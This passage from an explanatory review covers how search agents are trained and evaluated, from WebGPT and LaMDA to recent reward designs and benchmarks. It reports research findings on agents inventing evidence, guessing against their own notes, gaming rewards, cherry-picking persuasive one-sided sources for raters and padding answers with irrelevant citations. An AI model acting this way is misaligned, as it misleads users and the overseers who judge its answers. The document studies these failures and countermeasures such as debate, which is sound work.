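| Coverage added to the whole attempt's reward | 52.6% |
| Coverage credited to the query | 54.3% |

On questions that require several facts, giving the agent credit for individual queries raised F1 by 4.8 points. This agent found more of the necessary evidence than one trained on answers alone, but the two answered about equally well when given similar evidence, so the training had improved how it searched rather than how it read. The researchers also used these seven question sets to guide design decisions, so the gain on new questions could be smaller.

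Most existing questions don't come with a list of the passages they require. Liu, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *PiCA*, use a separate model to estimate f(t), the probability that an attempt will end in a correct answer, given everything up to search t. The reward for that search is

r(t) = log f(t) − log f(t − 1).

A search that raises the estimate from 20% to 40% gets a reward of log 2, or 0.69. One that leaves it unchanged gets zero, and one that lowers it from 40% to 30% gets −0.29. The intermediate terms cancel when these rewards are added, so the total is the logarithm of the last estimate minus that of the first, and an agent can't earn more by spreading the same progress over extra searches. As a further safeguard against reward hacking, Liu and colleagues subtract a penalty from the reward, starting with the third search.

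With a 3-billion-parameter model, PiCA averaged 39.6% exact matches, compared with 32.5% for Search-R1 and 33.6% for the best other system with results on all seven question sets. The gain was smaller with 7 billion parameters, though the paper's abstract gives it as 4.4% and the introduction as 2.2%. The estimating model was trained on about 60,000 labelled attempts at questions from MuSiQue, which is also one of the seven test sets and therefore not a wholly independent test.

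Another approach keeps a single reward at the end but makes it more informative. In *Harness-1*, Jiang, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained a 20-billion-parameter agent that collects documents for another model to use. The reward has separate terms for the relevant documents the agent found and for those it kept in its final selection, and the agent loses points if it finds evidence for the answer but leaves it out. Across eight test sets, its selections contained 73.0% of the relevant material on average, 11.4 percentage points more than those of the next-best open agent. The surrounding software also keeps track of documents and checked claims for the agent, so the reward explains only part of this result.

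### Correct answers without evidence

An outcome reward also gives full credit to a correct answer that came from memory or a lucky guess. Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026) argue in *SOAR* that this teaches agents to rely on memory when their searches find too little, and to invent the missing evidence. They had GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, judge whether each agent's reasoning depended on the text it had retrieved. The rate of fabricated evidence was 16.0% for Search-R1 and about 4% for their own system, SOAR.

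For each query, SOAR runs a search and also gives the model the query without the rest of the attempt. The agent sees both results, labelled by origin, and must declare which one it relies on. It earns an extra reward if its answer matches that source. This check only compares strings, so it can confirm that the answer appears in the declared source, but not that the model took it from there. With 3 billion parameters, SOAR reached 41.4% accuracy, compared with 37.2% for a newer version of Search-R1.

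Agents also answer when their own notes show that they don't know yet. Sin, Feng and colleagues studied this with models that process images as well as text (*Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs*, 2026). In one task, the agent has to find a red cylinder under one of four cups. After lifting cups 1 and 3 without finding it, the agent may correctly write that the cylinder could be under cup 2 or cup 4, then answer "cup 4" anyway. This guess is right half the time, and an outcome reward then gives it full marks.

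Before training, the models answered prematurely in 3% to 68% of the turns where the evidence was insufficient and their own notes still listed several possibilities. Sin and colleagues replaced the outcome reward with one based on the evidence. The simulator tracks which answers remain possible, so it can penalise the guess about cup 4 equally whether or not it is right. Lifting another cup carries almost no penalty. After this training, the rate of premature answers fell to between 0.1% and 2.2%, and accuracy rose by 17.1 percentage points on average. Training with ordinary outcome rewards lowered average accuracy by 1.0 point with GRPO and 5.1 points with PPO.

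These experiments used visual puzzles and simulated kitchens, not web search. Nobody can list every answer that remains possible during a web search the way a simulator can list every possible location of a cylinder. The improvement carried over to the kitchen tasks even though the researchers had no such list for them and did not train on them. A search agent might therefore also benefit from practice in simpler settings, though nobody has shown this yet.

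### Training on a snapshot, searching the live web

Training requires a huge number of searches. Running them on a commercial search engine costs money, and the results change from day to day, so other researchers can't repeat the experiment exactly. Some projects train on the live web anyway, while ZeroSearch replaces the search engine with a language model that imitates it.

Coelho, Magalhães and colleagues (2026), in *Effective Reinforcement Learning for Agentic Search by Recycling Zero-Variance Queries During Training*, trained search agents on ClueWeb22, a fixed copy of part of the web, and tested them with live search. A language model wrote the training questions from the stored pages. One question was which engine runs an open-source strategy game that the creator of Apache Spark, a data-processing program, contributed to as a student. Finding the answer, Pyrogenesis, requires information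 from several linked pages.

Demonstrations remain useful for training search agents, but language models can now provide them. GPT-4.1-mini, an OpenAI model, attempted 15,000 questions, and the researchers kept 6,300 attempts that followed the required format and reached the right answer. The smaller models first imitated these attempts and then practised on 10,000 other questions. Harness-1 also began by imitating a larger model, GPT-5.4.

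| Training | 1.7 billion parameters | 4 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 43.9% | 59.8% |
| Imitation | 55.2% | 64.1% |
| Imitation, then GRPO | 64.9% | 68.7% |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning with recycled questions | 66.0% | 71.3% |

The last row addresses a weakness of GRPO. If all attempts at a question succeed, or all fail, they get the same reward, so the model learns nothing from comparing them. With four attempts that each succeed with probability p, this happens with probability p⁴ + (1 − p)⁴, which is 12.5% when p is 0.5 and 66% when p is 0.9. Coelho and colleagues return such questions to the pool, because a question that is too hard now may become useful once the model improves.

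All these scores come from live search, so skills learned on the snapshot carry over to the live web. The study didn't include a matching agent trained on the live web, so it is unknown whether that would have worked better. Most of the test questions are also about facts that rarely change, so they are a weak test of how an agent handles news or conflicting recent pages.

### Questions without a single answer

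None of these rewards can score an answer to "Why did we decide that certain words are bad?" A good explanation could take many forms, and most would share few words with any stored answer. The same is true of a research report. Developers can instead use a rubric, as Ai2 (the Allen Institute for AI) does for DR Tulu. For the question about bad words, a rubric might give points for explaining how a word becomes taboo and for distinguishing insults from swearing, and deduct points for claiming that all such words share one origin. A rubric is less reliable than a known answer because its criteria may leave out something important.

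DR Tulu's instructions make its reports easier to check. Shao and colleagues tell the model to put citation markers around the exact words of each claim, with the identifiers of the snippets that support it. The model may use only identifiers that its searches returned. The same instructions cover questions with short answers, so one agent can write reports and answer short questions.

Outsiders know less about how companies trained their commercial products. *PaperSearchQA* describes OpenAI's deep research as a closed system and suggests that it probably used answer rewards before the first open search agents did. Alibaba, however, published a technical report on its Tongyi DeepResearch agent, and Coelho and colleagues based their own agent on its design.

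### What human preferences still supply

WebGPT depended on thousands of hours of human demonstrations and comparisons. For questions with short answers, search agents can now be trained without either. People now work on the questions instead. Many questions still come from datasets in which annotators wrote or answered them, and people also check the questions that models generate.

Reinforcement learning also seems to achieve more with these rewards. It accounts for most of Search-R1's improvement but added almost nothing to WebGPT once the system could choose the best of 64 answers. This is probably in part because a reward model becomes unreliable on answers unlike those in its training data, while a stored answer stays correct however unusual the model's behaviour becomes. The comparison is loose because WebGPT had already learned to search from demonstrations, which left less room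 for improvement, and its raters judged long explanations instead of short facts.

Human preferences still matter for those explanations. Exact-match scoring can't measure the relevance and coherence that WebGPT's raters judged. A rubric can partly measure them, but someone has to choose its criteria and their weights. In DR Tulu, a language model makes most of these choices, so researchers still need to ask readers whether they agree with them.

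## How much factual accuracy improved

Before its chatbots could search the web, Facebook measured how retrieved text affected hallucination. In *Retrieval Augmentation Reduces Hallucination in Conversation*, Shuster, Poff and colleagues (2021) gave dialogue models Wikipedia passages picked by trained retrievers. Retrieval reduced the share of replies containing a hallucination from 68.2% to between 7.9% and 21.5%, depending on the system.

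The test covered only 100 replies, and the raters were researchers from the laboratory that built the models. Using more passages raised the hallucination rate, perhaps because the models had more facts to mix up. Some of the models also became less engaging.

These error rates depend heavily on who does the checking. In a later chat test by the same laboratory, crowdworkers marked only 7.1% of replies from a model without search as factually incorrect, though that test also used different conversations and definitions.

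### LaMDA's measures on ten replies

Besides groundedness and citation accuracy, Google reported a third percentage for LaMDA, informativeness. Let N be the number of replies, C the number that make claims about the outside world, and S the number of those whose claims authoritative sources can support. Then

groundedness = S / C,

informativeness = S / N.

Citation accuracy concerns only the K replies that make explicit claims about the world beyond well-known facts. If U of these give the URLs of their sources, then

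citation accuracy = U / K.

Suppose a model gives these ten replies:

| Number of replies | Content | Makes a claim | Sources support it | Needs a citation | Has a link |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | "That's a great idea" | No | – | No | – |
| 1 | "Horses have four legs" | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| 3 | A fact about a tennis player | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 1 | A fact about a city | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
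| 1 | A wrong date | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| 1 | An invented award | Yes | No | Yes | No |

Seven replies make claims, and sources support five of them, so groundedness is 5/7, or 71%. Informativeness is the share of all ten replies that make supported claims, which is 5/10, or 50%. Six replies need a citation and four have one, counting the link beside the wrong date, so citation accuracy is 4/6, or 67%.

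If the model replaced the wrong date and the invented award with "That's a great idea", groundedness would rise to 100%, but informativeness would stay at 50%.

### What each stage of LaMDA's training added

Google tested the largest LaMDA on 784 turns from an existing collection of conversations. Three crowdworkers judged each reply, and the majority decided. LaMDA reached 73.2% groundedness and 65% citation accuracy.

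Thoppilan and colleagues also scored the model at two earlier stages, after pre-training alone and after fine-tuning for quality and safety. That fine-tuning taught the model to choose among its candidate replies but gave it no search tool. The final stage added the toolset and the Research step.

| Version (137 billion parameters) | Groundedness | Informativeness | Replies that make claims | Replies with unsupported claims |
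|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-trained | 57.9% | 41.3% | 71.3% | 30.0% |
| Plus quality and safety | 67.9% | 50.5% | 74.4% | 23.9% |
| Plus search (LaMDA) | 73.2% | 62.3% | 85.1% | 22.8% |

The last two columns are calculated from the first two. Dividing informativeness by groundedness gives C/N, the share of replies that make claims. Subtracting informativeness from C/N gives the share of replies with claims that the raters could not confirm.

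Groundedness rose by 10.0 points in the stage without search and by another 5.3 with search. The first gain was larger, probably because "sensible" replies also had to be free of obvious factual errors, so the quality classifiers could learn to reject some false replies.

Search raised the share of replies with supported claims from 50.5% to 62.3% but hardly changed the share with unsupported claims.

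Chance could account for a good part of the 5.3-point rise in groundedness, which is about twice its standard error with only 784 turns. The rise in informativeness is far too large for chance to explain much of it.

The raters' instructions also affect what these percentages mean. Groundedness is supposed to measure whether sources support a response's claims, but in the printed instructions, raters are asked, "Is B's response factually correct?" and told to check every claim with a search tool. They should answer "no" if any information differs from the general consensus in the search results or if a link does not open, and "not sure" if the facts are debated.

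Raters looked for evidence themselves instead of checking only the page that LaMDA cited. This makes groundedness closer to a measure of accuracy than its definition suggests, though the consensus among search results can be wrong. Neither metric shows how often LaMDA's links supported its sentences, because citation accuracy only records whether a link is there. A link can also raise citation accuracy when the answer was already correct without it. When asked who Shaun White is, the pre-trained model correctly answered "A pro snowboarder", while LaMDA called him an American snowboarder and linked to Wikipedia.

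For comparison, crowdworkers wrote replies to samples of the same conversations, with instructions to be grounded and informative. Their replies were far more grounded and informative than LaMDA's when they could use search, but less informative than LaMDA's when they could not. Thoppilan and colleagues caution that the workers had little training and no incentive to write high-quality replies, so even their results with search may understate how well a careful person could do.

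### LaMDA as Mount Everest

In another test, LaMDA played Mount Everest and had to teach people about the mountain. Google gave it the role with a single greeting, "Hi, I'm Mount Everest. What would you like to know about me?" A second version of LaMDA recommended music. Crowdworkers chatted with both versions and with two pre-trained models in the same roles, for 600 turns in total. Other workers then judged each reply three times.

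A reply counted as helpful if its information was correct, according to the rater's own research, and the rater also considered it useful.

| Role | Helpful, pre-trained | Helpful, LaMDA |
|---|---|---|
| Mount Everest | 18% | 65% |
| Music recommendations | 31% | 57% |

Accuracy explains only part of the difference between the pre-trained model and LaMDA. When a user asked the pre-trained model, playing Mount Everest, how tall it was, it replied that it was the highest peak on Earth and that the user was probably not worthy of such information. The claim about the peak was true, but the reply was rude and omitted the height. LaMDA, in the same role, answered that it was over 29,000 feet above sea level.

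About 30% of LaMDA's replies as Everest contained facts that raters could not attribute to a known source. Raters marked these replies as unhelpful, and they made up most of the 35% of replies that were unhelpful overall. The music version had different problems, with about 9% of its replies failing to recommend any music and about 7% containing a broken link.

In a conversation that Thoppilan and colleagues chose to publish, LaMDA played Mount Everest. A user asked who had climbed it first and then, "How old was Hillary then?" LaMDA correctly answered 33 and linked to Hillary's Wikipedia page.

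### Accuracy and preference in WebGPT's results

OpenAI evaluated WebGPT on three sets of questions, with two separate comparisons on ELI5.

| Test | Result | Who or what judged | What the result measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| ELI5, against demonstrators' answers | WebGPT preferred 56% of the time | Trained contractors who saw the references | Overall usefulness, with support as the first priority |
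| ELI5, against top Reddit answers | WebGPT preferred 69% of the time | New contractors who saw no references | Overall usefulness |
| TruthfulQA | 75% true, 54% true and informative | People | Truth and informativeness of the first 50 tokens |
| TriviaQA | 69.5% correct | Exact match with a stored answer | Accuracy of a short answer |

The 69% win rate on ELI5 measures how often people preferred WebGPT's answers, not how often those answers were accurate. Contractors also tended to prefer WebGPT's answers to the demonstrators', but probably for reasons other than accuracy, since Nakano and colleagues report that the two sets of answers were about equally accurate.

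OpenAI removed WebGPT's references for the comparison with Reddit, because Reddit answers rarely include any. It also hired contractors who had not seen the detailed rating instructions, in case the instructions didn't reflect what ordinary readers want. These contractors rated accuracy, coherence and overall usefulness, and used a search engine to check claims that weren't obvious to them.

Nakano and colleagues consider this comparison less meaningful than the one with the demonstrators. The contractors could probably tell the two kinds of answer apart by style, and facts are harder to check without references. The contractors also weren't allowed to open links, which put some Reddit answers at a disadvantage. Many questions on the forum had received only a few low-effort answers. The top answer to the question about "bad" words was two sentences recommending a podcast.

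The instructions also told contractors to accept any answer that had been accurate at some point in the previous ten years, so Barack Obama, Donald Trump and Joe Biden were all valid answers to a question about the current US president. The comparison therefore doesn't measure any advantage WebGPT gained from finding current information, which is one of the main reasons to search the web.

On TruthfulQA, the best WebGPT model gave true answers to about 613 of the 817 questions, and about 441 of those answers were also informative. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, it answered that you might cut yourself and that people might be angry with you, whereas GPT-3 repeated the superstition about seven years of bad luck.

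All three sizes of WebGPT gave a higher percentage of true answers, and of answers that were both true and informative, than any GPT-3 model. GPT-3 got its results partly by avoiding questions. With one set of instructions, its largest version answered "I have no comment" to 49% of them, while WebGPT almost always tried to answer. WebGPT still performed worse than people.

The comparison with GPT-3 is imperfect because people judged WebGPT's answers, while an automatic measure scored GPT-3's. OpenAI used the measure only for GPT-3 because it closely matches human judgements of GPT-3's answers but was not built for answers like WebGPT's.

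OpenAI also cut WebGPT's answers to 50 tokens and removed any incomplete sentence at the end, since TruthfulQA expects short answers. The 75% figure doesn't cover the text that was cut, which might have contained further false claims or corrected the first sentence. Cutting also left about 3% of the answers empty, and these counted as true but uninformative.

TriviaQA provides the clearest evidence that browsing improved accuracy. OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 on 256 trivia questions to extract a short answer from WebGPT's longer one, and fine-tuned another copy on the same questions without WebGPT's text. The version of WebGPT in this test was trained only on demonstrations and did not use a reward model to choose among its answers.

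| Test questions | GPT-3 alone | GPT-3 with WebGPT's answer | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 58.7% | 69.5% | 10.8 points |
| Question also in the training set | 75.9% | 86.3% | 10.4 points |
| Only the answer also in the training set | 61.6% | 73.2% | 11.6 points |
| Neither in the training set | 39.0% | 52.4% | 13.4 points |

The rows separate questions by their overlap with TriviaQA's training set, because a system trained on that set could repeat a memorised answer. WebGPT helped most on questions with no overlap. GPT-3 had trained on only 256 of the dataset's questions, so it may have scored high on the overlapping questions because those questions concern better-known facts.

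The strongest version of UnitedQA, the best earlier system, scored 70.5%. Another version, UnitedQA-E, scored 68.9% overall but only 44.3% on questions with no overlap. WebGPT used far more computation and searched the live web, whereas UnitedQA relied on the documents supplied with the dataset. But OpenAI blocked trivia websites, so WebGPT couldn't simply look up the questions.

None of these tests measured hallucination directly. Nakano and colleagues found that contractors struggled to spot subtle hallucinations, so they inferred from other evidence that WebGPT hallucinates less than GPT-3. They pointed to its accuracy on ELI5, which was similar to the demonstrators', and to Shuster and colleagues' earlier finding that retrieval reduces hallucination. That finding, however, came from short conversational replies and Wikipedia passages, not long answers based on web pages.

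### Memory and search at the end of 2025

The simplest way to measure what search adds would be to ask one model the same questions with and without a search tool. Most current benchmarks have a different purpose, such as SimpleQA, which tests what a model can recall. When OpenAI introduced SimpleQA in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024), GPT-4o and Claude both scored below 50%. Gemini 3 Pro scored 71% in the experiment on scoring rules by Kalai, Nachum and colleagues. This suggests that later models recall more, although different researchers ran the two tests.

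Some of SimpleQA's reference answers are wrong. *SimpleQA Verified* (2025) offers a cleaned set of 1,000 questions and specifies that models should answer them without tools. With search, the same questions would test how well a model finds a fact and reads it correctly.

*The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) tested memory and search separately on 15 commercial models. The researchers work for Google, whose Gemini 3 Pro came first overall. The memory test used 2,104 questions whose answers appear in Wikipedia.

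The search test has 1,884 different questions, most of which require several facts. One asks how many solo studio albums the person with the most-followed Instagram account in 2017 had released before that year (two). Another asks for the sum of the birth years of three Olympic boxers (5821). If a model has an independent 95% chance of getting each birth year right, it has only about an 86% chance of getting the sum right.

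| Model | Memory: correct | Memory: wrong | Search: correct | Search: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76.4% | 22.2% | 83.8% | 11.8% |
| GPT-5 | 55.7% | 31.0% | 77.7% | 13.2% |
| Grok 4 | 58.5% | 33.6% | 75.3% | 19.3% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 30.5% | 55.5% | 73.2% | 9.9% |
| GPT-5 mini | 16.0% | 16.4% | 67.9% | 9.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.2% | 34.9% | 63.9% | 23.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30.6% | 64.3% | 60.0% | 18.5% |

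The "wrong" figures are what remains after subtracting correct answers and cases where the model declined to answer. In the memory test, they may include a few answers the grader couldn't classify.

The search scores are fairly comparable between models because all of them used the same search engine, Brave, with the same tool description. For the same reason, the scores don't measure how well each company's own search product works. One Google model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, graded all the answers.

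The memory and search scores are not comparable with each other because the researchers chose the two sets of questions differently. They kept a memory question only if five open-weight models had all failed to answer it. They removed every search question that Gemini 2.5 Flash could answer from memory. Some parts of the search test also exclude questions that earlier Gemini models had answered correctly with search. This selection probably makes the search test harder for Gemini models than for their competitors.

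One part of the search test does compare accuracy with and without search. Its 932 questions replace a name with a description, so "John Lennon" becomes "Yoko Ono's spouse". Gemini models available when the researchers wrote the questions got 30% right without search and 38% with it. The eight-point gain is small, but these were older models, and the figures predate the final selection of questions.

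A model's accuracy from memory does not determine its accuracy with search. Across the 15 models, accuracy ranged from 15.7% to 76.4% in the memory test but only from 60.0% to 83.8% in the search test. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored about twice as high as Gemini 2.5 Flash in the memory test but only about four points higher in the search test. GPT-5 mini did well in the search test despite answering very few memory questions correctly.

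Searching more often did not reliably improve accuracy either. Gemini 3 Pro averaged 3.39 searches per question, fewer than most of the other models. o4-mini averaged 4.66 and answered only 66.2% of questions correctly.

The ranking also changes if wrong answers count as worse than unanswered questions. Claude 4.5 Opus answered fewer questions correctly than Gemini 3 Pro but also gave fewer wrong answers, because it declined 16.9% of the questions and Gemini declined 4.4%. All 15 models were right less than 90% of the time when they answered, so they would all have scored below zero under the rule, described in the first section, that deducts nine points for each error. They might have declined more often if their instructions had included such a rule.

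Models can give inaccurate answers even when they have a relevant document. In another part of FACTS, each model received a document of up to 32,000 tokens and had to write a long answer based only on it. Automatic judges assessed whether the answer was grounded in the document. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best with 74.2%, GPT-5 scored 69.6%, and Gemini 3 Pro scored 69.0%. The scores count whole answers, so most statements in the answers that failed may well have been correct.

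### Separating search, feedback and stronger models

Systems with web search usually differ from earlier ones in several other ways, so researchers need to change one thing at a time to separate the effects. The published results for Search-R1 come closest to this, because they cover the same models with and without search, and with and without reinforcement learning. Compared with answering from memory, search alone added 12.3 points for the 7-billion-parameter model, and reinforcement learning alone added 9.5. Together they added 25.0, slightly more than the sum. For the 3-billion-parameter model, search alone added 13.6 points, training alone 9.5 and both together 19.1, less than the sum. Part of the combined gain may come from the number of searches, since the trained model could search several times and the untrained one received the results of a single search. The training rewarded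 correct answers, so these figures don't measure the effect of human feedback.

WebGPT's 10.8-point gain on TriviaQA came from browsing learned from human demonstrations, without any other human feedback. No comparable test measured how much the reward model improved accuracy. Raters usually preferred the answer it ranked best out of 64 to a single answer, but Nakano and colleagues did not report both versions' scores on TruthfulQA or TriviaQA. Since raters gave priority to supported claims, the selected answers may have been more accurate, but the preference could equally reflect better coverage or clearer writing. GopherCite provides more direct evidence, because choosing among 64 attempts raised the share of plausible and supported answers on Natural Questions from 50.4% to 80.0%.

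The TruthfulQA comparison can't show what caused WebGPT's improvement over GPT-3, because WebGPT added web access, training on demonstrations and a reward model that chose among its answers. Nakano and colleagues attribute the improvement to a preference for reliable sources. They credit both Bing's filtering and their own instructions to contractors, so their explanation also combines search with human guidance.

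LaMDA was trained on human judgements of quality and safety before it was trained to search. This order could affect how much each stage appears to contribute, because the Research step might have corrected some of the replies that the classifiers rejected. Google did not report a version with search training alone, so the first stage's 10.0 points and the second stage's 5.3 are not fixed shares of the total. The second stage also combined the search tool with thousands of human corrections. Testing the finished model with the toolset switched off would have helped to separate their effects.

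LaMDA's results at different sizes do show what a larger model contributes.

| Parameters | Groundedness, pre-trained | Groundedness, LaMDA | Gain from fine-tuning and search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 45.0% | 53.0% | 8.0 points |
| 8 billion | 47.1% | 64.6% | 17.5 points |
| 137 billion | 57.9% | 73.2% | 15.3 points |

With fine-tuning and search, the 8-billion-parameter LaMDA model did better than the pre-trained 137-billion-parameter model. The smallest model gained the least, perhaps because it was worse at writing queries or using the results. On TruthfulQA, WebGPT's share of true and informative answers rose with model size, whereas GPT-3's did not.

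More recent models are also better at using the same search engine. On the FACTS search test, Gemini 3 Pro scored 83.8% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 63.9%, although the newer model searched slightly less often. Cheng and colleagues do not separate the effect of better pre-training from that of later training in search and reasoning. Newer models don't always do better. GPT-5.1 scored 62.4% on the same test, 15 points lower than GPT-5.

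## What still goes wrong, and the risks of live web access

An answer can mislead even when every claim in it is true and well sourced, because the model has left out contrary evidence. Tests such as TriviaQA don't detect this, since they only compare a short answer with a stored one. Citation audits can miss it too. In the audit of Google's AI Overviews, sources conflicted on only 1.4% of claims, but the auditors read only the pages that the summaries cited, so they would have missed any contrary page that Google's model left out.

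### One-sided sources

WebGPT's raters judged an answer by the passages quoted with it and didn't see what else the model had read. Nakano and colleagues acknowledge that this gives a model an incentive to cherry-pick references that raters will find convincing, even if they don't fairly reflect the evidence.

Suppose someone asks whether carrots help people see in the dark. Carrots supply vitamin A, which the eyes need in dim light, but extra carrots make no difference to people who already get enough of it. If a model answers "yes" and quotes only a page with the first fact, its answer is relevant, coherent and fully supported by a trustworthy source. An answer that also quotes a page with the second fact might beat it, because the raters' instructions gave credit for additional helpful information. But if both answers in a comparison rely on pages that leave out the second fact, neither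 shows the rater what is missing.

Cherry-picking can arise without reinforcement learning. WebGPT's final version made 64 attempts at each question and returned the answer its reward model scored highest. Even if only one attempt in 100 produced an unusually persuasive one-sided answer, a set of 64 would contain at least one such answer 47% of the time (1 − 0.99^64), and the reward model might well score it highest.

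Nakano and colleagues saw an early sign of the problem in WebGPT's tendency to accept the assumptions built into questions. They expect it to get worse with more subjective questions and with more capable models, which could presumably better predict what raters will find convincing. They also point out that GPT-3's biases influence what WebGPT leaves out when it searches and writes. Because WebGPT builds its answers from existing pages, it can also entrench beliefs that are already common.

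### Questions that assume an answer

Nakano and colleagues tested how much the wording of a question matters. They chose ten well-known conspiracy theories and ten common misconceptions, and wrote three questions about each, one sceptical of the belief, one neutral and one that assumed it was true.

| Topic | Sceptical question asks | Neutral question asks | Affirming question asks |
|---|---|---|---|
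| Moon landing | Whether it could have been faked | When it took place | Why the government faked it |
| Walt Disney | Whether he could be brought back to life | Where his body is | When he will be brought back to life |
| Carrots | Whether they could really improve night vision | Whether they improve night vision | How many to eat for better night vision |

All three sizes of WebGPT answered the resulting 60 questions. (The printed list has an eleventh misconception, which would make 63.) The researchers checked the central or specific claims in each answer and marked it inaccurate if they couldn't easily verify more than about a quarter of them. At every size, WebGPT tended to answer affirming questions inaccurately more often than neutral or sceptical ones.

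Nakano and colleagues call this evidence suggestive and the sample too small for firm conclusions. With 20 answers per wording, if the error rate is 30%, the standard error is about 10 percentage points for one wording and about 14 for the difference between two, so a gap of 20 points could easily be due to chance. The three models also answered the same questions, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between three separate experiments.

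The wordings also differ in more than their stance. The answer to "When did the moon landing happen?" is a date that thousands of pages give correctly. The affirming version asks for the motives behind something that never happened, so almost any direct answer will be false. In the questions about Emperor Nero, the sceptical version casts doubt on the accepted account, that he killed himself, instead of on the theory that he faked his death.

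The researchers also recorded whether each answer explicitly affirmed or refuted the belief. An answer that first affirmed the belief but then called it a myth counted as a refutation. Models of all sizes refuted the beliefs more often than they affirmed them, and the largest did so most. The wording of the question had no clear effect on whether the models affirmed or refuted the belief, so an affirming question may have made WebGPT's details less reliable without making it endorse the belief more often.

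A model that copies a question's assumption into its search query will tend to find pages that share that assumption. This happened in RARR when the query was the claim that California grows the most peaches. A conversation can also gradually lead a model away from a correct answer, as happened when LaMDA was asked about Yuri Gagarin and the moon.

Two findings suggest that it may help for an assistant to search for evidence against a question's premise before it answers. The 2026 study of over-searching found that models were more willing to decline unanswerable questions, which include those with false premises, when the search results contained negative evidence. GopherCite gave the right answer about the myth that people use only 10% of their brains, because several websites debunk it. Such a search won't help with false beliefs that nobody has debunked.

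### What a wedding looks like

A model can also fill in details that a question leaves open. Nakano and colleagues asked the largest WebGPT model, trained only on demonstrations, "What does a wedding look like?" and read 64 of its answers. Most assumed a Western wedding, often an American one, and 20 of the 64 included the word "America" or "American". Only four focused on another named culture: two on Croatian weddings, one on Indian and one on Vietnamese.

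Eight answers mentioned that there is no standard wedding, but seven of these still included at least one typically Western detail. Two of the eight said only that there is no standard *American* wedding. One of those two had the highest reward model score of all 64, so best-of-64 selection would have returned it. In this case, choosing by human preference would not have removed the assumption.

In many answers, the model also assumed that a couple consists of a man and a woman, or that the bride's father walks her down the aisle. When asked specifically about a Vietnamese wedding, it usually described one, so it had access to the information but didn't use it by default. Nakano and colleagues list the pre-training text, the web, the contractors and the research team itself as possible influences, but a single question isn't enough to separate their effects.

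A rater who checks each claim against its source would find little wrong with such an answer, since a page about American weddings does support a description of an American wedding. The fault is that the answer presents one country's custom as the general case.

### Citations that impress without supporting

How much harm a false answer does depends on whether anyone believes it. Nakano and colleagues warn that WebGPT's answers look more authoritative than GPT-3's, partly because of their citations, and that people tend to trust automated systems too much (automation bias). Suppose one system is wrong 40% of the time and users believe half of its answers, while a second is wrong 25% of the time and users believe 90%. If users are equally likely to believe true and false answers, the second system misleads them slightly more often, 22.5% of the time compared with 20%, even though it is more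 accurate.

In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected evidence on how citations affect real users. They ran a public website where people put their own questions to two anonymous models with web search and could vote for the response they preferred. In seven weeks in spring 2025, 11,650 users from 136 countries held 24,069 conversations with 13 models and cast 12,652 votes.

To find out which features of a response go with votes, they used the same kind of formula that turns reward scores into preferences,

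P(A preferred) = σ(s_A − s_B + β · d),

where s is a model's general strength, d is the normalised difference between the two responses on some feature, such as length, and β shows how strongly that feature is associated with winning. The last column of the table converts each β into the predicted win rate for a response that leads by one unit of d when the two models are equally strong.

| Feature | β | Predicted win rate |
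|---|---|---|
| Length of the response | 0.334 | 58% |
| Number of citations | 0.209 | 55% |
| Citations that support their claim | 0.285 | 57% |
| Citations irrelevant to their claim | 0.273 | 57% |

Irrelevant citations correlated with votes almost as strongly as supporting ones did. The figures in the last two rows come from about 800 conversations. A language model compared each claim in those conversations with its cited page, so the figures also reflect that model's mistakes.

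Miroyan and colleagues stress that these are correlations. Irrelevant citations may be more common in responses that users liked for another reason, such as wider coverage. An experiment could test this by showing users answers that differ only in their citations. More citations also don't guarantee a win. Models that reason before they answer cited fewer sources than comparable models that don't, apparently because they filtered out irrelevant pages. Yet the three best models, each with an average win rate above 60%, were reasoning models.

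When three experts judged 100 of the comparisons, they agreed with the users 68% of the time, excluding ties. Random voting would have given 50%, so the votes weren't careless. But users can't tell a supporting citation from an irrelevant one unless they read the cited page, and most probably don't. In the survey mentioned earlier, only one in four ChatGPT users said they click through to links, and people may overstate how often they do.

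A developer who trained a reward model on votes like these would train it to score an irrelevant citation nearly as high as a good one, and a model optimised against it could raise its score by adding links. WebGPT's contractors had to check the support for individual claims, at least in the tasks where OpenAI required every step of the procedure. Votes from ordinary users cost far less to collect but carry less information about whether claims are supported.

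Users' preferences also differed by type of source, even after the researchers controlled for the number of citations. Responses that cited technical sites, community platforms such as Substack, or social media did slightly better (β between 0.057 and 0.073), while those that cited Wikipedia did slightly worse (β = −0.071). Based on the rejected responses, Miroyan and colleagues suggest that Wikipedia articles are often too broad for the question or too slow to cover current events. In one case, users' preference seems reasonable because the losing response to a question about sports news cited Wikipedia, while the winner cited a news outlet with more recent information.

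### Letting models argue both sides

Nakano and colleagues propose countering cherry-picking with methods like debate, which reward models for finding evidence both for and against a claim. In a simple version, one model argues that carrots help people see in the dark and another argues that they don't. Each quotes its sources and can attack the other's. A person then judges which model made the better case, and training rewards that model.

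When a single model answers, the rater depends on it to mention the evidence against its own answer. In a debate, leaving out the page about people who already get enough vitamin A would be risky, because the opponent has an incentive to find it. The rater still needs no expert knowledge and does no independent research. Nakano and colleagues describe debate as a simple case of a wider family of proposals in which models help people evaluate models.

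They did not try debate on WebGPT, and it depends on an assumption that may not be true, that an honest debater can expose a misleading selection of sources more easily than a dishonest one can defend it. The Search Arena votes are some reason to doubt this, because a judge impressed by the mere presence of citations could side with whichever debater has more. But no one told the Search Arena voters which citations were irrelevant, as an opponent in a debate would.

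Debate also can't supply missing evidence. GopherCite answered that Red Bull gives you wings partly because few web pages deny it, and a second model searching the same web might find no more to quote. On settled questions, debate always has one model argue for the wrong answer. This matters less if developers use debate only to produce training judgements and show users a single answer, but the judges would still have to resist a well-argued falsehood. They would also need more than the ten minutes that WebGPT's contractors spent on an ordinary comparison.

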